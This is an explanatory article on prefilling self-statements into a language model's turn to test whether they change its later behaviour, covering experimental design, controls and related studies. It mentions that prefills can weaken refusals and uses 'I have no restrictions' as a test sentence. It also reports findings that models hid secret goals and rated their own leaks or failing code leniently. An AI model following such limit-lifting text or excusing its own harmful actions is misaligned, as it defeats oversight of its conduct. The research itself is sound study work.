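# Prefilled self-descriptions as a test of whether a language model's statements about itself change what it does

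## What a prefilled self-description is and what it can test

A prefilled self-description is a first-person sentence about a language model, such as "I am a careful assistant" or "I have no restrictions", that a researcher writes into the model's own side of a conversation. The model then continues the conversation, and the researcher measures its behaviour. The researcher chooses the sentence and keeps everything else the same, so if the model behaves differently after one sentence than after another, the sentences account for the difference.

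Chat models describe their traits, rules and intentions when users ask, and a description sometimes matches what the model goes on to do. Prefilling a self-description is a way to distinguish between possible explanations for the match. Few researchers have published experiments that insert a self-description and then measure behaviour it does not mention. Much of the evidence comes from closely related studies, such as those that install self-descriptions by training.

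### How a chat model writes its turn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each run takes the whole conversation so far as input, including what the model has already written, so a sentence at the start of a reply is part of the input for every sentence after it. The model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed throughout.

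Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, stresses that chat-trained models still only continue a sequence of tokens. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's. A chat template turns the list into one long sequence, with special tokens marking whose turn it is. These markers vary, even between models fine-tuned from the same base, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform much worse. To get a reply, the software usually appends the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes from there until it produces a token that ends the turn. Without the opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

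The assistant's turn is a stretch of text between markers, and the format doesn't require the model to have written it. A prefill is text that an experimenter places in that turn, which the model then treats as the start or the record of its own output. Hugging Face's library allows this by removing the end marker from the last message, so that the model continues the message instead of starting a new one. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide from the company that makes the Claude models, recommended prefills for fixing an output format or keeping the model in character. Its sample prefill is a short self-description. A user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the prefill has Claude deny having one, then pick green "because", and Claude has to continue from there.

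Support for prefilling has since shrunk. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not accept prefills, and that prefills can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October. Experimenters who want full control over the assistant's turn do best with a model with publicly downloadable weights.

### A short example

A user opens a conversation with the question "How would you describe yourself?" The experimenter fills in the assistant's turn with "I am a careful assistant." The user then writes, "My disk is full. Clear out the old project folder." The model generates its own responses from this point, and the experimenter records whether it asks for confirmation before deleting anything. A second set of runs changes only the inserted sentence, to "I am a text-based assistant."

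Both inserted sentences are self-statements, which are first-person sentences in which a model describes its traits, abilities, rules or intentions. They are also counterfactual self-statements, meaning the experimenter assigned them whether or not the model would have produced them. Here the inserted sentence is in a finished earlier turn, but it can also open the turn the model is about to write.

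The model keeps no separate record of who wrote each part of its input. A sentence it generated and the same sentence pasted in by a researcher are the same sequence of tokens. However, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that a model can sometimes detect that a passage differs from what it would have written.

Researchers already use first-person prefills to study how a model completes a statement about itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a set of twelve questions, each with an opening that the model must complete. One of the questions is "Are you different from a standard chatbot?", with the prefill "Yes. The most relevant difference is that I sometimes". In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) prefilled the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about being careful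 not to reveal a secret goal, and stopped just before naming the goal. The experiment described here instead prefills a complete self-statement and measures what the model does afterwards on another task.

### Two explanations for the same agreement

Without the experimenter's sentence, the model may still answer that it is careful and, a minute later, ask before deleting the folder. This conversation does not show that the model asked because it had described itself as careful.

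One explanation is a common cause. Training has left a disposition in the weights that separately produces the cautious self-description and the cautious act. If so, neither affects the other, and the model would still have asked for confirmation if it had described itself as reckless or not described itself at all.

The other explanation is text-mediated self-conditioning. The model's statement stays in the conversation, which is the input for every later token, so the statement itself affects the behaviour. In this diagram, an arrow runs from the disposition to the statement and another from the statement to the behaviour. Changing the statement would change the behaviour, even with the same weights.

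All three arrows can be present at once, and in most models they may well be. The open question is then how much the statement affects behaviour.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, draw nearly the same distinction for questionnaires. In "common-cause coupling", a stable state of the model shapes both the self-report and the behaviour. In "within-session context priming", the two agree only if the self-report is still in the input when the model acts. They warn that agreement within a single conversation is only a correlation, and that the question that elicits the self-report can also affect the result. Asking a model whether it intends to follow some policy can work as a weak instruction to follow it, so that both answer and behaviour shift towards the policy. A compliant model may also endorse whatever policy the question proposes, so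 that its answer mostly reflects the question. In the diagram, this adds an earlier piece of text with arrows to both the statement and the behaviour.

Their remedy is to ask for the self-report in one conversation and test the behaviour in a fresh one. Any remaining agreement between the two cannot be caused by the text of the self-report, because the model no longer has that text. A prefill instead keeps the statement in the conversation and removes every influence on which statement appears there. The disposition in the weights no longer determines the statement, and neither does the question before it, which is identical in all the runs.

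### The quantity that the experiment estimates

Call the self-statement S and the behaviour Y. In the example Y is 1 if the model asks for confirmation and 0 if it does not, so that the average of Y over many runs is the share of runs in which it asks. The experiment estimates

E[Y | do(S=s)] − E[Y | do(S=s0)]

where E stands for an average, s is the statement of interest ("I am a careful assistant") and s0 is the comparison ("I am a text-based assistant"). A value of 0.10 would mean that the model asks for confirmation 10 percentage points more often after s than after s0. The number is always relative to s0. The same statement could show a small effect against a neutral sentence and a large one against "I am a reckless assistant".

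The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It means that someone sets S from outside, which removes every arrow pointing into S and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. If the common-cause diagram is complete, no path then leads from S to Y, and the difference is zero. If the statement influences Y through the text, that path remains.

Without the "do", E[Y | S=s] is the average among conversations in which the model happened to say s. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can differ from E[Y | do(S=s)]. A company collects 500 conversations from each of two versions of an assistant. Version A, which was trained to be cautious, calls itself careful in 90% of conversations and asks before deleting in 80%. Version B calls itself careful in 10% and asks in 20%. In the remaining conversations, both versions use the neutral sentence. What either version says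 about itself has no effect on how often it asks. An analyst who pools the data finds 500 conversations with the careful statement, 450 from A and 50 from B, and the assistant asks before deleting in 74% of them. In the other 500 it asks in 26%. The 48-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the versions. If the analyst instead inserts each sentence into half of each version's conversations, the expected rate is 50% in both groups.

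With one model and one fixed conversation, no hidden disposition is left to vary, because each token depends only on the text before it, the fixed weights and chance. So if the model sometimes writes s and sometimes s0 at exactly the same point in a conversation, comparing what follows each sentence gives the same answer, on average, as inserting the sentences.

Such groups are hard to get from spontaneous statements. A model that calls itself careful 999 times in 1,000 leaves almost nothing to compare with, and it may never write "I have no restrictions". Spontaneous statements also seldom differ in only one sentence. The model adds a qualification or reasons for a paragraph first, and that text can influence the behaviour too. An experimenter can instead insert a sentence that the model would hardly ever write, and control the text around it.

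The estimate includes every effect the sentence has, even those unrelated to the model describing itself. For example, the word "careful" might have had as large an effect in a message from the user.

### What researchers expect to find

Humans have a self-model that "both shapes and is shaped by behavior", and *On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 research agenda, asks whether the same is true of language models. A model's picture of itself could instead be "essentially epiphenomenal", a by-product with no causal effect on behaviour, at least under normal conditions. The author finds this plausible but would be surprised if it were true.

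A self-description in a model's input can change the text that follows even if it is borrowed or false, and an accurate one may have no influence. Scepticism about self-descriptions often starts with their origin. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traces models' statements about their own minds to the text that developers trained them on, above all to small, hand-picked sets of example dialogues, and concludes that such statements are good evidence of that origin and poor evidence of any inner state. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) recommends treating a model's account of its own behaviour as a generic forecast about AI assistants. Both arguments concern whether self-descriptions are informative. Neither work claims that they have no effect on what a model does, and the arguments would not support that claim.

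The case for steering rests on how models treat text as evidence. On the view that Marks and colleagues set out, a model learns during its first, large-scale training on text to simulate many characters, and post-training, the later phase that turns it into an assistant, refines one of these, the Assistant. Whatever already stands in the Assistant's turn is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Once a reply has opened by agreeing to a request, they argue, the model infers that the Assistant is most likely complying and continues accordingly. Applied to a self-statement s in a conversation c, the idea comes to an application of Bayes' rule:

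p(character | c, s) ∝ p(s | c, character) × p(character | c)

The first factor on the right is how likely a given kind of character is to say s, and the second is how probable that character was beforehand. The predicted effect of a sentence depends on both. Nearly any assistant would say "I try to be helpful", so that sentence is weak evidence about which character is speaking. "I have no restrictions" is much stronger evidence, but it will still have little effect if post-training has left the model almost certain of who the Assistant is.

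Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, also write that the self-descriptions models acquire in training "may systematically alter their preferences and behavior". To test this, they fine-tuned open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the running process, after filtering out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or an action. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a later change in behaviour need not be caused by any sentence in the conversation. A prefill doesn't change the weights, so it tests the narrower claim that a self-description influences behaviour by being in the conversation.

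People who expect a self-description to influence a model's behavior can still disagree about why. If the Assistant is one simulated character among many, "I am careful" should have much the same effect as a narrator's "the assistant is careful". Asvin G. and Lindsey raise another possibility, which they call enaction. During pretraining, a model's output doesn't affect the text it sees next, so nothing trains it to distinguish that output from other text. Post-training might, because the Assistant's words are then actions that shape the model's later input. If so, a self-description could influence the model more than a narrator's description because it appears as the model's own words.

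## Writing the self-statements and choosing where to insert them

Self-statements make different kinds of claim, and each kind predicts something different about what the model will do next.

### What the sentence claims

A trait claim such as "I am a careful assistant" describes a general tendency rather than a specific act. If it influences the model as a description of the speaker, it should change behavior in several unrelated tasks. The model should ask more often before deleting a folder, check its arithmetic more, and recommend fewer risky investments. If only the folder task changes, the claim probably had a narrower effect, perhaps because it mentioned carefulness just before a risky request.

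A model may also treat a claim about its own traits as it would a claim about anyone else's. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines how models keep track of the traits of several people or things in one conversation by reading those traits from the model's internal activity. Traits that the assistant stated about itself appeared there in much the same form as a third party's, and the study found no special treatment of self-descriptions in any model it tested. This result is about how models store the information, so they may still act on self-descriptions differently.

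A claim about ability, such as "I am good at mental arithmetic", can change what the model attempts. The model may answer at once instead of using a calculator, or sound more confident. The claim can't add a skill that the weights lack, so a claim of low ability can reduce accuracy more than a claim of high ability can raise it. An experimenter should therefore record what the model tries separately from whether it succeeds.

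The permission claim "I have no restrictions" and the rule claim "I never give medical advice" both describe what the conversation allows, so they are close to instructions. A developer could put almost the same words in the system message ("You have no restrictions"), and models are trained to follow such messages. A model that breaks a rule after a permission claim may be treating the claim as an instruction, without any change in what kind of assistant it takes itself to be. This result would show that the text influences the model's behavior, but it would be weak evidence that the model's view of itself does.

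An intention, such as "I will ask before I delete anything," names the act that the experimenter will measure. It is likely to shift that act more than a broad trait does, but for an uninteresting reason: it is a plan, and the model only has to carry it out. Intentions are still useful as a check, because if even a stated intention leaves the act unchanged, a null result for "I am a careful assistant" is weak evidence about traits.

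### Matched sets of sentences

A test that uses only one pair of sentences can't separate the effect of a claim from the effect of its wording. A matched set therefore contains the statement, its opposite and paraphrases of both, and the sentences in each pair have equal length and a similar tone. The table gives six sentences for "careful" and six for "no restrictions".

| Claim | Statement | Opposite | Words in each |
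|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | I am a careful assistant. | I am a daring assistant. | 5 |
| Careful | I would rather check than guess. | I would rather guess than check. | 6 |
| Careful | I tend to take few chances. | I tend to take many chances. | 6 |
| No restrictions | I have no restrictions. | I have many restrictions. | 4 |
| No restrictions | No rules limit my answers. | Some rules limit my answers. | 5 |
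| No restrictions | I can answer however I like. | I cannot answer however I like. | 6 |

"Daring" is a better opposite for "careful" than "careless" is, because an assistant could call itself daring with some pride. Calling itself careless would be admitting a fault, so the two statements would differ in tone as well as in meaning. The second pair uses the same six words in a different order, so the presence of a word like "careful" can't explain a difference in their effects. Statements with the same number of words may still have different numbers of tokens, which the experimenter can check with the model's tokenizer.

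With three pairs, where a_k is a statement and b_k its opposite, the estimate is the average difference:

(1/3) × Σ_k ( E[Y | do(S=a_k)] − E[Y | do(S=b_k)] )

It also helps to look at the difference for each pair, because different patterns can give the same average. If the three pairs change the rate of asking for confirmation by 10, 11 and 12 percentage points, the average is 11. It is also 11 if the first pair changes the rate by 33 points and the other two don't change it. The second pattern suggests that the word "careful" or "daring" in the first pair had an effect, but gives no evidence that the trait itself matters.

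Researchers can quickly check that a self-statement makes the intended claim by showing a model only the statement and the two candidate traits, and seeing whether it picks the right one. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, where they inserted passages that argued for one of two everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. Before using a passage, they had another model guess which option it favoured, and they dropped the passages it misjudged.

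Testing a permission claim also requires a rule that the model can follow or break. Prefills can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so an experimenter can test a harmless rule instead. The system message might limit answers to 60 words while the user asks for a full explanation of the tides, or it might tell the model to end every answer with an invented codeword, "tavolin". A short program can check either rule. The codeword gives a clearer result, because a model that writes 63 words may have miscounted rather than ignored the limit.

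If the rule is already in the system message, "I have no restrictions" is false when the model appears to say it, while the opposite statement is nearly true. The model may then react to the contradiction. The experimenter can avoid this by having the user introduce the rule after the self-statement.

### Where the sentence goes

The table shows the four main placements, using the request to clear out an old project folder.

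| Placement | Text before the insertion | Inserted text | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished current turn | The user asks the model to clear out the folder. | "I am a careful assistant." | The model writes the rest of the same reply. |
| Completed earlier turn | The user asks, "How would you describe yourself?" | "I am a careful assistant." | The user asks the model to clear out the folder, and the model writes a new reply. |
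| Reasoning block | The user asks the model to clear out the folder. | "I am a careful assistant." | The model continues its reasoning, then writes its reply. |
| Several earlier turns | The user asks three questions about the assistant, one at a time. | One of the three "careful" sentences as each answer | The user asks the model to clear out the folder, and the model writes a new reply. |

When the prefill is an unfinished current turn, the model has to continue it. It can qualify the sentence or change direction, but it can't start over. Wang and colleagues used openings of 15 to 30 words that stopped mid-sentence. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 was given an opening that praised blockbuster games, continued it for a while, and then said it would lean toward indie games.

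The openings in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* also stop mid-sentence. This is a drawback when testing later behaviour, because the model finishes the self-statement itself and the statement then differs between runs. A complete sentence avoids this, but it can still look out of place, since few assistants would answer a request to delete files by describing their character.

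Putting the self-description in a completed earlier turn removes that awkwardness, because the user has just asked for one. The model then answers a new message and can ignore, act on or contradict the description. Wang and colleagues also did this, inserting a whole answer in favour of one option and then a fixed message asking for a final choice. In a test of an unrelated behaviour, the second message would contain a different task and no mention of the description.

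The reasoning block is the text that some models write before their answer, often hidden from the user. A self-statement there can influence the plan before the model has committed to a reply, and the model can also dispute it in the reasoning that follows. In a reply, "I am a careful assistant" may be meant to reassure the user, but that is less plausible in reasoning the user isn't meant to see. Wang and colleagues started an imitation reasoning block in the visible reply when a provider didn't let them prefill the real one. They call this imperfect because visible text between reasoning tags isn't equivalent to the model's own hidden reasoning.

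Putting the description in several earlier turns presents it as an established pattern, but it also adds text that could affect the result, including the user's messages. Those messages should therefore be identical in every run. Wang and colleagues studied conversations in which another model played the user. The assistant's earlier messages influenced what that model asked next, so the researchers could not attribute differences to the assistant's text alone.

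Placement also affects how often a model notices the insertion, so results from one placement may not carry over to another.

### Which models accept a prefill

The available placements depend on what the provider supports. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to Claude models, a request that ends with a partial assistant message returns an error on models without prefill support. Completed assistant messages are still allowed earlier in the conversation. The API merges consecutive assistant messages into one turn, so repeated self-statements need user messages between them to stay in separate turns.

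The restriction on Claude Opus 4.6 also applies to the two models covered by Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Both models control when and how much they reason, and developers can't turn the reasoning off. Each reasoning block carries a signature that ties it to the conversation before it. If an experimenter edits an earlier message and sends back reasoning that came after it, the request fails by default. To avoid this, the experimenter can remove the reasoning blocks or write the earlier turns from scratch without any. In practice, experimenters can insert self-statements for these models only in a completed earlier turn.

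Wang and colleagues prefilled three older Claude models, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic set end dates of November 30, 2026 for Sonnet 4.5 and January 22, 2027 for Opus 4.5, and lists none for Haiku 4.5. A published experiment on a hosted model can therefore become impossible to repeat within a year or so, although Anthropic's June 2026 *Release notes* include an invitation for researchers to request continued access to the retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

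For other companies, testing prefill support directly is more reliable than relying on a list. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers, by sending each an assistant turn that stopped mid-sentence, such as "I prefer coffee because I". A combination passed if the model continued the sentence in all three trials, and failed if the model restarted with a greeting or repeated the opening. Of the 75 combinations, 23 passed. They went on to study models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

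Software between the experimenter and the model can also change the placement of a self-statement. Agno's *append trailing user message*, a documentation page for an agent-building library, describes a setting that adds a user message, by default "continue", when a conversation ends with the assistant's text. The library turns this setting on automatically for Claude 4.6 and later. An experimenter who thought the model was finishing a prefilled reply would then be measuring its response to a completed turn and a new request. Logging the exact text sent to the model would reveal the added message.

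Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. An experimenter who runs one locally controls the whole token sequence and can insert the self-statement at any point, including inside a reasoning block if the model uses one. Asvin G. and Lindsey, for example, prefilled the openings of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's replies. No provider can later withdraw the ability to prefill, and others can repeat the experiment with the same weights.

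### How much to insert

The shortest self-statement is one sentence. A paragraph is stronger, but it usually adds new claims as well as length. The matched set avoids this because its three "careful" sentences together make a 17-word paragraph that repeats one claim in different words, and the three opposites make another of the same length. Putting one sentence in each of three earlier answers spreads the same 17 words over the conversation, which tests the effect of arrangement while keeping the amount of text constant.

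The most detailed evidence on longer self-descriptions comes from *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), which is similar to the prefill experiment. It tested whether a model can describe itself well enough for another model to make the same choices. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves in about 100, 500 or 2,000 words. The researchers used each description as the system prompt for other models and for a fresh copy of the model that wrote it. The study doesn't measure an authorship effect or the effect of an assigned sentence, because it put no text in the assistant's turn and let each model choose its own content.

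The models then answered 110 questions with two options each, for example whether they preferred a rounded figure for a headline or the exact one. From repeated answers, the researchers estimated how often a model chose each option. They compared two models with the score

F = 1 − (average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the questions)

where the divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. F is 1 if the models choose with identical probabilities on every question and 0 if they always choose opposite options.

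| System prompt | Author compared with its own usual choices | Other models compared with the author |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ("You are a helpful assistant.") | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Self-description, about 100 words | 0.935 | 0.878 |
| Self-description, about 500 words | 0.918 | 0.875 |
| Self-description, about 2,000 words | 0.917 | 0.880 |

The right-hand column shows no benefit from length. Other models were slightly less like the author after reading its description than under the generic prompt. The middle column shows that the descriptions moved even their own author away from its usual choices. This shift grew between 100 and 500 words, then levelled off. Some of it would have happened with any text. Unrelated prose, on subjects such as ocean currents, left the models at 0.942 to 0.954, and at 100 words the researchers found no clear difference between such prose and a self-description.

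Wording and framing mattered little. In the "framed" version, the researchers told the author model that its text would run another system and should make that system reproduce the author's choices. At 500 words, this changed other models' similarity to the author by only 0.001. Having a different model paraphrase the description changed the average gain from −0.004 to −0.007. The average gain was −0.013 when the researchers added an instruction to answer exactly as the described entity would, and −0.005 when they moved the description into the user's message. Babu and colleagues put the upper limit of the average gain below 0.01 for every self-description they tested in the system prompt.

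Averages can hide large differences between individual texts. Writing new 500-word descriptions from the same request changed the score of a given pairing by 0.022 on average, more than the average loss of 0.018 from reading a description of that length. An experimenter who tests a single paragraph could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the paragraph's claim.

Some short texts with definite content did steer the choices. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words, each telling a model to adopt a particular outlook. One of them, "guardian", favours caution and human oversight. When other models read a policy, their choices moved 0.198 closer to those of a model running under it. The researchers also asked each model under a policy to describe itself, and reading this first-person description moved other models' choices 0.185 closer. Reading 2,000 words of ordinary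 self-description moved them 0.010 further away on the same questions. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the policies produced unusual choices and so left other models much further to move.

An experimenter who finds no effect from one sentence therefore has more reason to try a more specific claim than a longer one. But a more specific claim is also more like an instruction. The policies were themselves instructions, and a description written under a policy may repeat its wording.

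Models can pick up unintended patterns from repeated examples. In another part of the study, the system prompt listed 30 of the author's past choices, always with the chosen option first. Models given this list picked the first option in new questions 62.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% under the generic prompt. Similarly, three earlier answers that each consist of a self-description might teach a model to open its fourth answer with one. Longer answers that mention the trait at different points would make this less likely.

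### Who writes the sentence

Writing the sentences by hand gives the experimenter the most control, because they can change "careful" to "daring" and leave everything else alone. But the sentences may not sound like the tested model, and a change of style can reveal an insertion. When Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted passages, Claude models became much more likely to identify the passages as not their own, though no more likely overall to depart from them.

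Another model can write many paraphrases quickly, but it brings its own style and may add claims. Wang and colleagues asked for paraphrases that kept the same position and arguments at about the same length, then checked again which option the text favoured. Showing the paraphrasing model examples of the tested model's replies also helps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this kind of imitation made the tested models less likely to say that someone had inserted the text.

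Selecting sentences from the tested model's own answers gives the most natural text but the narrowest range of statements. Models' self-descriptions are mostly generic, and *Strangers to Themselves* finds that asking in the first person also makes them more favourable. A thousand answers to "How would you describe yourself?" may contain hundreds of sentences about care and none about taking chances. The answers may also contain instructions. In the Quine Test, gemma4-31b wrote a description that included an instruction to claim to have no preferences, and a fresh copy given that description often declined to choose.

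Sampled text also contains many stock phrases. Šekrst counted "as an AI language model" in several training collections and found no occurrences in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens. The phrase is more than 9,000 times as frequent in a set of post-training examples as in Dolma, another pretraining collection. Such a phrase may evoke the disclaimers that surround it in training, so it should appear in every sentence of a matched set or in none.

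An experimenter can choose the claim and still keep the style close to the model's own by having the model write the self-statement. For example, the experimenter can ask the model for a sentence in which an assistant calls itself daring, then insert that sentence in a separate conversation. Wang and colleagues similarly had the tested model write passages for a position they had assigned, including positions it did not normally take.

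Even so, the model will usually find one side of a pair more natural than the other. With open weights, the experimenter can measure this from the probability the model gives to each token t_i of the sentence s in the conversation c:

log p(s | c) = Σ_i log p(t_i | c, t_1, …, t_(i−1))

If "I am a daring assistant" is far less probable than "I am a careful assistant", it may have a larger effect simply because it is more surprising. Choosing pairs of sentences with similar probabilities reduces this problem. If no such pair exists, reporting the probabilities lets readers check whether the less probable sentences also had larger effects.

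## Comparison conditions that separate self-conditioning from other effects of the text

Suppose a model asks for confirmation more often after "I am a careful assistant" than in a conversation with nothing inserted. The inserted sentence caused the difference, but perhaps not because it describes the model. It also made the conversation longer, added the word "careful" to the model's input, set a sober tone and suggested that the user wants careful work.

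Length alone may affect a model's choices, since even unrelated prose shifted them in the Quine Test. Babu and colleagues used two styles of unrelated prose, sensory description and encyclopedia-like explanation, so that the result would not depend on the mood of a single passage. Reading another model's self-description moved a model almost as far from its usual choices as reading its own, with similarity scores of 0.926 for the other model's description and 0.918 for its own. A researcher who tested only the model's own description might have credited the whole shift to the model reading about itself.

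### What each comparison rules out

Each row of the table gives a version of the "careful" prefill with one aspect changed. If that version has the same effect as the original, the rival explanation in the last column is probably right.

| Comparison | Turn | Text | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler of equal length | Assistant | "I am a text-based assistant." | Any self-description of this length has the effect. |
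| Opposite statement | Assistant | "I am a daring assistant." | Raising the subject of risk has the effect, whatever the sentence claims. |
| User's statement | User | "You are a careful assistant." | The claim has the effect whoever makes it. |
| Quotation | User | "Another assistant wrote, 'I am a careful assistant.'" | Reading these words is enough. |
| System instruction | System | "You are a careful assistant." | The model treats the sentence as an instruction. |
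| Third-person version | Assistant | "The assistant is careful." | The word "I" makes no difference. |
| Sampled statement | Assistant | A sentence the model itself produced when asked to describe itself | The model's own wording has the same effect, so unusual wording is not responsible. |

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026), which tests whether financial agents keep to an assigned persona, includes a good example of neutral filler. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received its mandate only at the start. In others, the researchers repeated either the mandate or a regulatory notice of the same length, in the same position, at every step. The probability of the intended persona was 66.5% with the mandate given once, 62.7% with the repeated notice and 87.3% with the repeated mandate, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

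A regulatory notice matches the length of a mandate but is a different kind of text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used closer controls. It gave models a persona through question-and-answer pairs containing biographical facts, then replaced these with neutral pairs in the same format, such as one about Antarctica, or with facts from other personas' biographies. In one test the mixed biographies still produced part of the effect, though in Qwen 3 8B they produced none. Some of an apparent persona effect can therefore come from biography in general. A test of self-statements could likewise use two fillers, "I am a text-based assistant" and a sentence about, say, the weather. A difference between their effects would show what self-description does regardless of the trait.

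The opposite statement is most useful alongside a neutral one, because a gap between "careful" and "daring" doesn't show which of the two sentences changed the model's behavior. Researchers also need to account for the direction of each claim, since opposite effects can cancel out when pooled. When *FinPersona-Bench* pooled personas with opposing mandates, the difference between the repeated mandate and the notice disappeared (p = 0.72), although the mandate had large effects on individual personas.

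Even a well-matched pair may differ in more than one trait. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk can shift the phone-case colour the model chooses for that user. Similarly, "careful" may suggest a formal or slow assistant, and either might ask more questions. An experimenter can check this by also measuring something that carefulness should not affect, such as how formally the model greets the user.

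Moving the sentence to the user's turn changes whom it describes, because the "I" in "I am a careful assistant" then refers to the user. The user can instead write "You are a careful assistant", which still describes the model but changes the words, or quote another assistant saying the original sentence, which keeps the words but describes that assistant. Both versions are worth running, because a difference between their results may come from whom the sentence describes. Putting a sentence about someone else in the model's own turn, such as "The other assistant is careful", helps separate the effect of whom the sentence describes from the effect of who says it.

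If a sentence sampled from the model's own answers changes the model's behavior much more than the hand-written sentence does, the hand-written one may be less effective because its style doesn't match the model's.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher gives a model tasks that leave out a necessary detail, such as "Book us a table for Friday," which gives no time or number of guests. The researcher measures the share of tasks on which the model asks for the missing detail.

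In the own-turn runs, the user first asks the model to describe itself, and the researcher fills in the answer with either the careful or the neutral sentence. In the quoted runs, the user first quotes the same sentence and says that another assistant used it to describe itself, and the researcher fills in the model's reply with "Okay." Both kinds of run therefore have the same number of turns before the task.

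| Where the sentence appears | Careful | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own turn | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Quoted from another assistant | 50% | 41% | 9 points |

The content effect is 16 points in the model's own turn and 9 points when quoted. The authorship effect is the extra change in the own turn:

(58 − 42) − (50 − 41) = 16 − 9 = 7 percentage points

Of the 16-point effect in the own-turn conditions, 9 points also occur when a different assistant is the speaker, so a researcher who ran only the own-turn conditions would credit too much to the model describing itself. Comparing only the two "careful" conditions would also mislead, because 1 point of their 8-point gap also appears with the neutral sentence and probably comes from the change in format. That leaves a 7-point authorship effect, which could easily be chance if there are few tasks.

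If the quoted sentence had also produced a difference of 16 points, the authorship effect would be zero. Text-mediated self-conditioning could still occur, because the model's statement would still change its later behaviour, in the same way as a description of anyone else would.

### Evidence that authorship matters

The closest studies use answers, arguments or code instead of self-descriptions, and most measure what the model does next with the same material. They are evidence that authorship can matter, but they don't show how much it would matter if the text were "I am a careful assistant" and the task were unrelated.

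Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran something close to the two-by-two design. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, showed it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In half of the conditions they replaced its first answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. In a further experiment, they told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Showing the answer then had no clear effect on how often the model changed it (31.3% hidden, 33.2% visible).

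On an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's visible first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned this inserted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it wasn't simply copying the earlier line. A prefilled claim that the model can easily check may therefore have little influence.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more easily persuaded by an argument labelled as its own. They used seven models and 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each model first wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers, then answered each question normally in a new session. If it was right, a user message presented one of its arguments for a wrong answer and asked the question again. Half of these challenges gave no source for the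 argument. The other half added a note that the model had produced the reasoning in a separate earlier session when asked the same question.

The note raised the average rate of changing a correct answer from 48.7% to 55.7%, or by 7.1 points before rounding. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Llama-3.1-8B's rate could hardly rise because it was already 97.3% without the note. But Gemma-4-26B's rate rose by only 0.9 points, even though it started at only 23.0%.

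This label was in the user's message, not a prefill, and the experiment had no comparison in which a label attributed the reasoning to another assistant. Some of the 7.1 points may therefore come from mentioning any source, or from learning that the argument was a response to the same question. Nikeghbal and colleagues did test arguments written by other models, but without a label. These changed answers 1.6 points less often on average than the model's own unlabelled arguments, with differences in both directions for individual models. So who wrote an argument mattered little on average when nothing in the conversation identified the writer.

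In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from three families rate the correctness or risk of code, emails and other actions on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, the researchers prefilled the same action as the assistant's earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

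For code, the researchers checked the ratings against software tests using AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. The baseline score shows that the model could distinguish these patches from working ones when a user presented them. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action.

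The cross-model control tests whether a patch gets a higher rating just for being in the assistant's turn, whoever wrote it. Models rate each other's patches in the same formats. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. Across pairs of models, moving a patch into the assistant's turn raised its rating most when a model was rating its own patch. Models therefore rated the same patch more leniently when it appeared as their own work, but the format alone usually wasn't enough to cause this.

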